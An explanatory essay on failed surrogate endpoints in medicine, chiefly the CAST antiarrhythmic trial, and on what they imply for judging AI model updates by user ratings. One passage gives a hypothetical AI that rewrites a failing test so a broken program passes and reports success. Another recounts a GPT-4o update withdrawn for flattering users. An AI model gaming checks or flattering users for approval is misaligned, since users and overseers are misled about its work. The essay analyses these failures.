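# Failed surrogate endpoints in medicine and what they imply for user ratings of AI

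## What surrogate endpoints and user ratings are

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters, assuming that a treatment's effect on the measure predicts its effect on the outcome. Surrogates are common in medicine. A trial of a blood-pressure drug may record blood pressure instead of strokes, and a trial of a cancer drug may record the size of tumours instead of how long patients live. AI developers do something that looks similar when they judge a new version of a chatbot by how often users give its answers a thumbs-up. Both practices raise the question of when an improvement in the measure shows that what we care about has improved too.

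### True endpoints and their substitutes

An endpoint is the variable that a trial measures to answer its question. A precise definition of an endpoint typically covers what investigators assess, when they assess it and with which tools, according to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a joint glossary of the US drug regulator and the US government's medical research agency. For example, "died within five years of joining the trial" is an endpoint, but "got better" is too vague.

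The true endpoint is the outcome that matters in itself. Medicine's usual test, which comes from Robert Temple, a longtime official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is whether an endpoint directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. The biostatistician Thomas Fleming relied on this test in a talk recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) counts a bone fracture with symptoms as a true endpoint, but not a fracture without symptoms, because the patient doesn't feel it.

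A surrogate fails Temple's test by definition, because it "does not measure the clinical benefit of primary interest in and of itself", as the glossary puts it. Researchers expect it to predict that benefit. The evidence for this expectation can range from very little to a great deal, so the glossary grades surrogates as candidate, reasonably likely or validated.

Researchers accept surrogates mostly because they make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper, as DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020) explain in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*. Deaths and strokes take years to accumulate, and most patients in a trial will have neither, whereas blood pressure can be measured in every patient on the day they enrol. Many things besides the treatment also influence whether a patient lives or dies, which dilutes the effect a trial can detect. Fleming's talk gives the example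 of gut bacteria that resist the antibiotic vancomycin and can cause dangerous bloodstream infections. Testing whether a drug prevents those infections would have taken more than 1,000 patients, so researchers were drawn to the quicker option of checking whether the bacteria had disappeared from the gut.

Researchers sometimes use a surrogate endpoint to spare patients hardship. Those planning a trial of gamma-interferon in children with an immune disorder considered measuring how well the children's bodies killed bacteria instead of waiting for infections, which would have meant giving half of the children three placebo injections a week.

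### Randomization, treatment effect and relative risk

Suppose 2,000 people with high blood pressure join a trial of a new drug. A computer assigns 1,000 of them to the drug and 1,000 to a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient, by chance, which is called randomization. If people chose for themselves, those who took the drug might be sicker or more careful about their health, and nobody could separate the drug's effects from the effects of those differences. Randomization spreads such differences about evenly across the two groups, including those nobody recorded. If the groups' results then differ by more than chance can explain, the drug is the cause.

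After three months, average blood pressure has fallen by 12 points in the drug group and by 2 points in the placebo group. The treatment effect is the average difference between the groups, here 10 points. The other 2 points of the drug group's fall would have happened without the drug. After five years, 80 people in the placebo group (8 percent) and 60 in the drug group (6 percent) have died, so the treatment effect on death is a reduction of 2 percentage points.

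Relative risk expresses the same result as a ratio. 6 percent divided by 8 percent is 0.75, so people on the drug had three quarters of the risk that the others had. A relative risk of 1 means no effect, and above 1 means harm. The drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, which DeMets and colleagues call a classic example, tripled the death rate, a relative risk of about 3. Relative risk doesn't show how large the risk was to begin with, so a fall from 8 deaths in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000 also gives 0.75.

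The example also shows why surrogates are so appealing. Even with 2,000 people, luck alone would produce a gap of 20 deaths a little under one time in ten, which is too often to meet the usual standard of one in twenty. To have a nine-in-ten chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the investigators would need about 3,400 people in each group and five years. A trial that measured blood pressure instead would need only about 50 people in each group and three months, assuming changes in blood pressure have a standard deviation of 15 points.

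The small trial, though, shows only a treatment effect on blood pressure, and we have to infer that the treatment also reduces deaths. That inference is fairly safe for blood pressure, which Fleming and Powers class as a validated surrogate for several families of blood-pressure drugs, but most markers have not been validated.

### Diagnosing, predicting and standing in

Doctors use the same marker for different purposes, and it is easy to assume that a marker that works for one purpose also works for another. Prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that doctors measure in the blood, is one example.

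PSA helps doctors detect prostate cancer (diagnosis) and estimate how a patient's disease will progress (prognosis). Prognosis is prediction in the everyday sense, but the glossary reserves "predictive biomarker" for a marker of who is likely to respond well or badly to a given treatment. Fleming said in his talk that correlation is enough for both diagnosis and prognosis. If patients with high PSA tend to fare worse, PSA is useful for prognosis, whatever the reason for the link.

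Using PSA in place of the true outcome in a treatment trial is harder to justify. A correlation observed without the drug cannot show whether a drug that changes PSA will also change what happens to the patient. Fleming and Powers expect PSA to be unreliable for this purpose because the tumour, not the protein, causes the symptoms and deaths. A drug that lowered PSA without affecting the tumour would improve the test result but not the patient's health. Under Fleming's definition, a surrogate is valid only if the intervention's effect on it reliably predicts the intervention's effect on the true endpoint.

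### User ratings and A/B tests

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Developers often change a model after release, and each change is called a model update. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two updates to one ChatGPT model, GPT-5.3 Instant, in March 2026. The first made answers more accurate and cut needless caveats, and OpenAI wrote that it "directly reflects user feedback". Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has described a system that trains its model on users' interactions and can release a new version every five hours.

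A user rating is a user's own verdict on a response or a conversation, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a heart, or a choice between two answers shown side by side. Ratings are easy to collect and plentiful in total, but few users give them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that about 0.1 percent of the messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart. The hearts clustered in certain kinds of conversation, such as personal writing and emotional bonding with the AI, and users often left one to say goodbye. Companies also log behaviour. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's social chat characters, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tracked whether a user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. This behaviour is informative, but it isn't a rating because the user hasn't given a verdict.

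Developers measure the effect of an update with an A/B test. They randomly assign some users to the changed version and others to the current one, then compare the two groups. This is effectively a randomized trial, and it yields a treatment effect in the same sense. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to one of three versions of a Meta model, with at least a million prompts for each version. One was a baseline, and the developers had trained the other two to attract hearts, one more strongly than the other. Relative to the baseline, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the milder version and by 28 percent with the stronger one. If the baseline was near the usual 0.1 percent, the stronger version raised the count from roughly 10 hearts per 10,000 messages to roughly 13.

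A/B tests have the strengths of randomization, but they are short. The tests Nie and colleagues describe lasted seven days each. Seven of the eight newly deployed models beat the baseline on how many people used the characters and how much they used them, but the tests could not have detected a harm or benefit that takes a month to develop.

### The two uses of ratings

Developers use ratings when they train a model and again when they decide whether to release it.

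OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the main steps in training a model. Developers take a model that has already learned from text, train it further on examples of good responses, and then apply reinforcement learning. In this last step, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Users cannot rate every response produced in training, so developers who want to train on ratings usually build a reward model, a second model that estimates what rating a response would get. Han and colleagues built theirs from a million past responses, each labelled by whether it had received a heart. They gave its score a weight of 0.1 or 0.3 in training, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness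 and 0.3 for safety.

Some researchers use ratings less directly. Nie and colleagues found that signals from live users were noisy even after heavy filtering, and relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators. They used predicted thumbs-ups to choose good responses for the model to imitate, and they say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open research question.

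Companies also use ratings as evidence when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that once a candidate model has passed its safety checks, the company runs an A/B test with a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Similarly, in November 2025 xAI quietly moved a growing share of its traffic to early versions of Grok 4.1. It reported that the new model won 64.78 percent of blind comparisons with the previous one.

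One set of ratings can serve both purposes. Han and colleagues also used their reward model to forecast ratings before release. Over ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live A/B tests. They proposed to hold back any version whose score fell, alongside separate checks for safety and factual accuracy. The correlation doesn't show how well hearts measure user satisfaction, for which Han and colleagues call them "practical proxies". OpenAI also used ratings for both purposes in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model had begun to flatter its users.

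Ratings can also be used for diagnosis. OpenAI observed in its account of that update that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Thumbs-downs are therefore a good way to find bad answers. But a fall in thumbs-downs may not show that an update made the model better, just as PSA can help find a cancer and still be a poor measure of whether a cancer drug works.

### Alignment, and the correspondence with medicine

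Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody checks. Suppose a user asks an AI system to repair a program that fails an automated test. An aligned system repairs the program, while another system might rewrite the test so that the broken program passes. Both can report success, and a user who reads only the report may give both a thumbs-up.

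With that, the two fields can be set side by side.

| In medicine | In AI |
|---|---|
| Drug | Model update |
| Patients in a randomized trial | Users in an A/B test |
| Surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure | User rating |
| True endpoint: how a patient feels, functions or survives | Aligned behaviour |

Others have already applied the theory of surrogate endpoints to AI products, though they choose different surrogates and true endpoints. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, treats each change to a product as equivalent to one clinical trial. The surrogate is a score from tests that a company runs before any user sees the change, and the true endpoint is what an A/B test then measures among users, such as engagement, revenue or the share of problems solved. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) treats quality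 scores for a sales dialogue as the surrogates and an actual sale as the clinical outcome, and calls the parallel "precise". Both use true endpoints that a company can count. Using alignment as the true endpoint is more demanding, because the users' verdict is then no longer part of that endpoint and becomes another measure that needs checking.

Whether a measure is a surrogate also depends on what one wants to know. Medical researchers accept patients' reports of pain as a true endpoint because the purpose of a painkiller is to relieve pain. If a model update is meant to produce answers that users like, ratings measure that fairly directly and are not a surrogate. They become one when someone cites them as evidence that the system does what people intend. It remains to be examined whether ratings are good evidence of that, and whether a model update resembles a drug closely enough for medicine's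 experience to apply.

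## The CAST trial: drugs that suppressed arrhythmias and raised deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began in 1987, revealed the best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint. Cardiologists were giving heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias, because they believed this would prevent deaths. The surrogate was the number of extra heartbeats, and the true endpoint was survival. Two of the three drugs in the trial suppressed patients' extra beats but more than doubled their death rate.

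### Why doctors suppressed extra heartbeats

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle. Many survivors then have early extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, often without noticing them. Sudden death in these patients usually comes from a ventricular rhythm so fast or chaotic that the heart stops pumping blood, and doctors thought the extra beats were a warning sign of it. Writing for the James Lind Library, the cardiologist John Hampton (2015) recalled that around 1980 it was fashionable to believe that a drug had to suppress these "warning" arrhythmias to reduce deaths after a heart attack.

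Extra heartbeats after a heart attack did predict death. In *Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?*, Bigger, Weld and Rolnitzky (1982) analysed 24-hour heart recordings from 430 heart attack survivors. The 26 percent who had at least ten extra beats an hour were 2.6 times as likely to die within a year as the others. With 63 cardiac deaths in all, that implies a risk of roughly 27 percent against 10 percent. Patients whose extra beats came in pairs or runs had 3.2 times the risk of those without them. Extra beats often accompanied a weakened heart, which is dangerous in itself, but they still predicted death after Bigger and colleagues allowed for other risk factors. They wrote that drugs could control about 90 percent of these arrhythmias, but that no definitive trial had yet shown whether controlling them saved lives.

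The Institute first ran a pilot study to see whether such a trial was feasible. It compared four drugs with a placebo in 502 patients over a year (American College of Cardiology, *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study*, 2010). The study counted a drug as successful in a patient if it removed more than 70 percent of the extra beats and more than 90 percent of the runs. Flecainide did so in 83 percent of patients. The placebo met the same standard in 37 percent, because extra beats come and go without treatment. Encainide also beat the placebo, and both drugs appeared to cause fewer adverse effects than the placebo did. The pilot was too small to show an effect on deaths, but it gave the investigators enough confidence to test encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine, in the main trial.

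Doctors were already prescribing flecainide and encainide before CAST had results. Flecainide reached the US market in 1986 and encainide in 1987. The FDA had approved them for immediately life-threatening arrhythmias, and for less severe ones that caused symptoms if the doctor judged the benefit worth the known risk of making the rhythm worse. According to *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989), the manufacturers played down that risk in a large marketing campaign, and the drugs became extremely popular for suppressing benign extra beats. In April 1989 the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

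### A trial only for patients who had responded

According to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the investigators planned to randomize 4,400 patients at 27 centres. They recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and few or no symptoms from them.

Each patient began with a run-in phase in which both patient and doctor knew which drug was being taken. The aim was to find a drug and dose that cut extra beats by at least 80 percent and runs of them by at least 90 percent, according to the Institute's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Only patients who reached both thresholds and tolerated the drug continued. The investigators then randomly assigned each of them to the drug that had worked or a matching placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. By the end of March 1989, they had randomly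 assigned 1,727 of 2,309 recruits.

The run-in made CAST a severe test of the surrogate, because the investigators compared only patients whose arrhythmias the drugs had already suppressed. The drugs' failure to reduce deaths therefore couldn't be explained by too few patients responding, as it might be in an ordinary trial.

The run-in also favoured the drugs by removing patients who reacted badly to them. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)* (Wyse, Hallstrom and colleagues, 1991) followed 318 patients who survived the run-in but were not randomized, most of them because the drugs had failed to suppress their extra beats or had caused adverse events. Of these patients, 8.5 percent died or were resuscitated from cardiac arrest, compared with 4 percent of those on placebo. The non-randomized patients were older and had weaker hearts, however, and the difference was no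 longer statistically significant when they were compared with similar placebo patients.

Some of the responses were probably due to chance. *Avoiding interpretive pitfalls when assessing arrhythmia suppression after myocardial infarction* (Pratt, Hallstrom and colleagues, 1991) found that 27 percent of patients in the pilot study's placebo group seemed to show a 70 percent suppression after a single follow-up recording, and 48 percent after six. CAST's higher threshold made such chance responses rarer but didn't rule them out. However, including patients who passed by chance would only have diluted any benefit from suppression, so it can't explain why more people died on the drugs.

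### The deaths

In April 1989 the trial's independent safety board reviewed the interim data and was surprised to find far more deaths on encainide and flecainide than on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs that month and published the figures in August in their *Preliminary report* (1989). The final count, summarised in Journal Watch, included a few more patients and deaths. The average follow-up was ten months in both analyses.

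| Outcome | Drug | Placebo | Extra events per 100 treated | Patients treated per extra event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests, 1989 | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) | 3.3 | about 30 |
| All deaths, 1989 | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) | 4.6 | about 22 |
| All deaths, final | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) | 4.8 | about 21 |

In the final figures, the two death rates differ by 4.8 percentage points, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated for ten months. Allowing for chance, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one in 14 to one in 40. A commentary in Sensible Medicine, *Publication Bias and Therapeutic Fashion*, gives a figure of one patient killed for every 29 treated, but that counts only arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests.

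The drugs raised the risk most for arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests, which they were supposed to prevent. The relative risk for these was 3.6 in the 1989 report, compared with about 2.4 for all deaths in the final count.

Moricizine had shown no clear harm by then, so the investigators continued with it alone in a second phase, CAST-II. To improve the chance of showing a benefit, they recruited patients with weaker hearts and more serious arrhythmias, who had more to gain (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). They also added a placebo group to the run-in. In the first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, against 3 of 660 without it, or about one extra event for every 48 patients. Among those who went on to long-term treatment, there were 49 arrhythmic deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily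 be due to chance. The investigators stopped the trial in August 1991, when they estimated the chance of showing a survival benefit at under 8 percent.

The early moricizine deaths also point to a gap in the original design. CAST's first run-in had no placebo group, and the randomized comparison excluded deaths that occurred during it. If encainide and flecainide also killed some patients in their first days on either drug, the figures in the table understate the harm of starting treatment.

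### How the drugs probably killed

Each heartbeat is a wave of electrical activity that crosses the heart muscle. A muscle cell joins the wave when sodium ions flow into it through channels in its membrane. Flecainide blocks those channels and comes off them slowly (Tamargo, Capucci and Mabo, 2012, *Safety of Flecainide*). This slows the wave throughout the heart and makes cells harder to excite, which would explain why there are fewer extra beats. Encainide belongs to the same class of drugs.

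The block is stronger when the heart beats fast and in cells that have partly lost their normal electrical charge, as happens when they lack oxygen. In a damaged heart, the electrical wave can therefore cross an injured area so slowly that the muscle on the far side has recovered by the time it arrives. That muscle fires again, and the wave starts to circle, driving the ventricles several times a second until the rhythm breaks down and the heart stops pumping. On this account, the same action of the drug removed the extra beats and made the fatal rhythm more likely, but counting extra beats captured only the first effect.

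Randomization leaves little doubt that the drugs caused the deaths, but the mechanism is less certain, and the investigators' final report on the two drugs described it as unknown. The evidence for slowed conduction is circumstantial but fairly consistent. Maloney had suggested within months that the drugs could make a fatal rhythm easier to trigger when the heart's blood supply next ran short. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Pratt and Moye, 1990) pointed out that the excess deaths continued throughout the trial, whereas doctors had expected any drug-induced arrhythmia to appear soon after treatment began. We would expect this timing if the drugs became lethal when a patient had a new episode of oxygen shortage.

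*Prevalence, characteristics and significance of ventricular premature complexes and ventricular tachycardia* (Denes, Gillis and colleagues, 1991) found that patients with more extra beats before treatment had a higher risk of death in the drug group, but not in the placebo group. An extra beat may be more dangerous in a heart where the drug has slowed conduction, which could explain the difference, but the evidence for a difference is weak because the placebo group had only 26 events. The drugs also reduce the force of the heart's contraction, and 11 patients on them died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo. Some of those patients may have died because their hearts pumped too weakly, without any fatal arrhythmia.

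Flecainide is still used. Tamargo and colleagues report that European guidelines recommend it for some patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, if they have no structural heart disease. This also suggests that the danger depends on damaged heart muscle.

### Estimates of deaths across the United States

The most famous estimate comes from the writer Thomas Moore. *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration Approval of Flecainide and Encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997) quotes his book *Deadly Medicine* (1995) as attributing more than 50,000 deaths in two years to antiarrhythmic drugs. *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*, from Testing Treatments, cites a later, higher estimate that at their peak the drugs killed more Americans every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. About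 47,000 Americans died in action in that war, so this estimate implies nearly twice Moore's yearly rate.

An estimate of this kind is an excess death rate multiplied by a number of patients. If all 200,000 people on encainide or flecainide had faced CAST's excess of 4.8 percent, the drugs would have killed about 9,700 of them in ten months, or some 23,000 in two years. An estimate of 50,000 must also include deaths from older antiarrhythmic drugs, which CAST did not test.

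Even the lower number assumes that everyone taking the drugs resembled the patients in CAST, but many did not. Some had never had a heart attack and took the drugs for rhythm problems in the heart's upper chambers. A safety review of one of the drugs, *Encainide*, reports that 301 patients with such problems had slightly lower mortality than a matched sample of the US population. If only a quarter of the 200,000 resembled CAST's patients, and the drugs did not harm the others, the estimate falls to about 2,400 deaths over ten months.

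Anderson and colleagues tested Moore's claim against national statistics. US death rates from coronary disease fell in a nearly straight line from 1982 to 1991, with no rise while the new drugs were selling. The rate was 126 per 100,000 in 1985, before flecainide, 110 in 1988, when sales peaked, and 103 in 1990, after sales had collapsed. They concluded that the data easily ruled out an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

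This is good evidence against a sudden wave of deaths from the two new drugs, but much weaker evidence against Moore's broader claim. Anderson and colleagues also found that total sales of this family of antiarrhythmics fell slightly in the two years before CAST, so the new drugs were mostly replacing older ones. If the older drugs were also killing patients, those deaths were already part of the trend, and switching drugs would not have caused a visible rise. The test also assumes that the death rate would otherwise have kept falling in a straight line, even though treatment of heart attacks was changing quickly that decade. A toll in the thousands is plausible, but nobody has a reliable count.

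### Why practising doctors could not see the harm

Doctors who prescribed flecainide could see it working because heart recordings showed fewer extra beats. More than nine in ten CAST patients were still alive after ten months on the drugs. Those who died were heart attack survivors with arrhythmias, whom doctors already expected to be at risk.

No doctor could have told from treating 20 such patients for ten months whether the drug was raising deaths. At CAST's rates, we would expect 1.7 deaths among 20 patients with the drug and 0.7 without it. About half of the doctors who prescribed the drug would see one death or none, while about half of those who prescribed nothing would see at least one.

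Comparing patients with one another would have been even more misleading. In CAST, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40 percent fewer arrhythmic deaths than those whose beats were hard to suppress, because they were at lower risk to begin with. A doctor who noticed that the patients with the best heart recordings lived longest would naturally have mistaken their lower risk for a benefit of the drug.

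Doctors also had little visible warning of the danger. *New insights into the definition and meaning of proarrhythmia*, a 1994 analysis by the CAST and pilot investigators, examined 3,840 patients during the run-in, when doctors were watching closely for worsening rhythms. Arrhythmic deaths were three times as common on the drugs as on placebo, 1.6 percent against 0.5 percent, but nonfatal dangerous rhythms and increases in extra beats were no more common. False alarms were also common. In the pilot study, Pratt and colleagues found that 19 percent of the placebo patients had a serious event within a year that doctors could have blamed on a drug.

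Collecting more cases did not help without a comparison group. Pratt and Moye note that the manufacturers' records, which covered more than 3,000 patients, showed no sign of the danger that CAST found in about 750 patients on the drugs.

Researchers who expected deaths could discount even a randomized comparison. In 1980 Hampton's team in Nottingham began a trial of lorcainide, a drug of the same class, in 95 patients who had just had heart attacks. The drug reduced serious arrhythmias, but nine of the 48 patients who took it died, against one of the 47 on placebo. Chance alone would produce such a gap less than one time in fifty. Hampton recalled that this "did not worry us particularly", because the team had expected an overall death rate of about 10 percent and the causes of death showed no pattern. The team had designed the trial to measure arrhythmias, so they treated the deaths as a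 chance finding. Several journals rejected the paper, and the results did not appear until 1993, four years after CAST stopped testing encainide and flecainide.

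## Why a good predictor can be a misleading surrogate

Extra heartbeats predicted death after a heart attack, yet CAST showed that suppressing them with drugs could kill patients. Both can be true because a drug may affect the marker, the outcome or both in ways that the disease alone does not.

### Four causal routes to failure

*Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) diagrams four ways a surrogate can fail. Fleming went through them again, with examples, in the 2011 talk that the Institute of Medicine recorded.

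**The marker is off the causal path.** A disease can change the marker and cause a bad outcome without the marker contributing to the outcome. For example, pregnant women with HIV are much more likely to pass the virus to their babies if they have few CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. According to Fleming, giving these women interleukin-2, a protein that makes CD4 cells multiply, raises the count but does not affect transmission, because the count plays no part in how the virus reaches the baby.

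Fleming cited no trial for that claim, but two trials published together in 2009, ESPRIT and SILCAAT, are good evidence for a related one. They tested interleukin-2 in about 5,800 adults already taking HIV drugs. It raised their CD4 counts, but recipients were no less likely to die or develop the infections typical of AIDS. Evidently, a high count produced by the drug did not indicate the lower risk that a naturally high count does.

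**The drug blocks only one of several disease paths.** A marker can lie on a causal path and still mislead if the disease has other paths to the same outcome. Researchers hoped to judge drugs against vancomycin-resistant gut bacteria by whether the bacteria disappeared from the gut. Fleming objected that the same bacteria also live on the skin and can reach the blood from there. Suppose that 60 percent of bloodstream infections began in the gut and 40 percent on the skin. A drug that cleared every patient's gut but did not reach the skin would score perfectly on the surrogate and prevent at most 60 percent of the infections. It might prevent fewer because, as Fleming pointed out, bacteria can survive in the gut at levels too low for a stool test to detect. Fleming's objections are reasons to doubt the surrogate, not trial results.

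**The drug works by a path that the marker misses.** The surrogate then makes a good drug look useless. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get serious infections because their white blood cells cannot kill bacteria properly. Researchers testing gamma-interferon were tempted to measure only bacterial killing, but they worried that this might mislead them and ran a placebo trial that measured serious infections. Gamma-interferon reduced these infections by about 70 percent but had no measurable effect on bacterial killing. If the researchers had relied on the surrogate alone, they would probably have abandoned an effective treatment. Fleming could only guess how it worked. It may have killed bacteria at a level the test could not detect, or helped antibiotics get into cells.

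**The drug affects the true endpoint in a way the surrogate doesn't capture.** This is called an off-target effect. Milrinone makes a weak heart pump harder and improves surrogate measures such as cardiac output, the volume of blood pumped each minute. The PROMISE trial, published in 1991, randomly assigned 1,088 people with severe heart failure to milrinone or a placebo. Over about six months, 168 of the 561 patients on milrinone died (30 percent), compared with 127 of the 527 on placebo (24 percent), or one extra death for about every 17 patients treated. Milrinone raises the level of calcium inside heart muscle cells, which strengthens each beat but can also set off dangerous rhythms. These rhythms are a likely explanation for the extra deaths, but the trial did not confirm it.

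Off-target effects can also cancel a real benefit. Fleming described an analysis of 50 trials of early cholesterol-lowering treatments. The treatments reduced LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries, by about 10 percent. Deaths from heart disease fell, deaths from other causes rose, and overall survival did not change. The surrogate correctly predicted the effect on the heart but not the effect on survival, which is what matters to patients.

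Off-target effects can go unnoticed even when a trial's results match the surrogate's prediction. Fleming imagined a diabetes drug that cuts heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20 percent, just as its effect on blood sugar would predict. The drug might also have an unmeasured benefit and an unmeasured harm of equal size. Investigators can measure only the net effect, so they would conclude that blood sugar captured the drug's whole effect on these outcomes. A similar drug with the harm but without the extra benefit would then do worse than they expected.

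### A cancer drug that delayed progression while more patients died

Cancer researchers often use progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, in place of overall survival. The BELLINI trial (Kumar et al., 2020) shows how much the two can differ. It enrolled 291 patients whose multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, had returned or resisted treatment. All received two standard drugs. The investigators randomly assigned two thirds of the patients to also take venetoclax, which disables a protein that keeps the cancer cells alive, and one third to take a placebo.

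In a myeloma trial, median progression-free survival was 22.4 months with venetoclax and 11.5 months with placebo. But after a median follow-up of about 19 months, 41 of the 194 patients on venetoclax had died (21 percent), compared with 11 of the 97 on placebo (11 percent). In March 2019 the FDA stopped new patients from joining trials of venetoclax for myeloma. Infections probably explain part of the difference in deaths, since eight patients on venetoclax died of infections during treatment and none on placebo did.

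Progression-free survival counts deaths as well as progressions. It still improved because progressions greatly outnumbered deaths, and a large delay in progression outweighed some extra early deaths. The measure also excludes any death that occurs after a patient's first progression.

The early result rested on only 52 deaths, and the gap narrowed later. After nearly four years, the risk of death with venetoclax was about 1.2 times that with placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. It is therefore uncertain whether venetoclax shortened lives overall. The drug nearly doubled progression-free survival, which would have led doctors to expect longer lives, but the longer follow-up still gives no sign that these patients lived longer. Patients whose cancer cells carried a particular chromosome rearrangement did seem to benefit, so the drug may have helped some patients and harmed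 others.

### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia gave the most dangerous kind of failure a name, the surrogate paradox, in 2007. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, set out their definition using average causal effects. An average causal effect is the difference between the average result if everyone had something and the average if nobody did. If higher values are better on every measure, the paradox occurs when all of the following hold:

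- The treatment's average causal effect on the surrogate is positive.
- The surrogate's average causal effect on the true endpoint is positive.
- The treatment's average causal effect on the true endpoint is negative.

Gamma-interferon was therefore not a case of the paradox, because it helped patients. A drug that merely does less good than its surrogate suggests is not a case either.

Other researchers use a looser definition. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, for example, requires only that a better surrogate value be associated with a better outcome, whether or not it causes that outcome. This is closer to what doctors usually know. They can see that patients with fewer extra heartbeats live longer, but they cannot randomly assign people to have fewer without using a treatment that may have other effects.

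In 2013, VanderWeele traced the paradox to three sources. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* restates them as questions to ask about any proposed surrogate. Might the treatment harm patients directly, without acting through the surrogate? Might the surrogate and the outcome be correlated only because something else influences both (confounding)? Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those in whom it affects the outcome?

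**Direct harm.** This is the off-target effect again, and simple arithmetic shows how it can outweigh a real benefit. Suppose that 80 percent of untreated people with a poor surrogate survive. A good surrogate adds 10 percentage points to anyone's chance of survival, and the treatment itself subtracts 15. As a formula,

survival = 0.80 + 0.10 (if the surrogate is good) − 0.15 (if treated).

The treatment raises the share of people with a good surrogate from 40 to 90 percent.

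| | Share with a good surrogate | Survival with a good surrogate | Survival with a poor surrogate | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 40% | 90% | 80% | 84% |
| Treated | 90% | 75% | 65% | 74% |

The treatment gives an extra 50 percent of patients a good surrogate, which raises their chance of survival by 10 points and overall survival by 5. But it also directly lowers everyone's chance of survival by 15 points, so overall survival falls by 10. Nobody could detect this fall by looking at either the treated or the untreated patients alone, because in both groups those with a good surrogate are 10 points more likely to survive.

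A similar drug that improved the surrogate in more patients would not help much. Even if every treated patient had a good surrogate result, the gain would be only 6 points, so survival would still fall by 9.

**Confounding.** Now suppose that the marker is slightly harmful but more common in healthy people. Half of the population is robust and half is frail. The marker is present in 80 percent of the robust and 20 percent of the frail. Having it lowers a person's chance of survival by 5 percentage points, from 90 to 85 percent in the robust and from 60 to 55 percent in the frail.

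People with the marker survive more often than people without it (79 percent versus 66 percent) because most of them are robust, while most people without it are frail. But a treatment that gave everyone the marker would not make any frail person robust, and it would reduce overall survival from 72.5 to 70 percent. This is a paradox only in the looser sense, because the marker itself is harmful.

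The paradox can also occur when the treatment acts only through the surrogate and the surrogate is beneficial on average, because the treatment may change the surrogate in people who are harmed by that change and not in people who would benefit. Suppose the surrogate is off in everyone before treatment. In 60 percent of people, the treatment switches it on, which lowers their survival from 80 to 70 percent. In the other 40 percent, switching it on would raise survival from 50 to 90 percent, but the treatment can't switch it on in them.

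The treatment improves the surrogate on average, giving a good one to an additional 60 percent of people. The surrogate's average effect on survival is also positive. Giving everybody a good surrogate would lower survival by 10 points in 60 percent of people and raise it by 40 points in the other 40 percent, for a net gain of 10 points (16 minus 6). Yet treatment reduces survival from 68 to 62 percent, because it improves the surrogate only in the people whom a good surrogate harms. A doctor who looked at the treated patients would probably miss this, because 70 percent of those with a good surrogate survive, compared with 50 percent of the others.

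The treatment's true effect is a loss of 6 points, but multiplying the two averages (60 percent of people times a gain of 10 points) gives a gain of 6. Yin and colleagues explain that the multiplication is valid if the treatment acts only through the surrogate and no unmeasured factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome. In this example, the type of person is such a factor.

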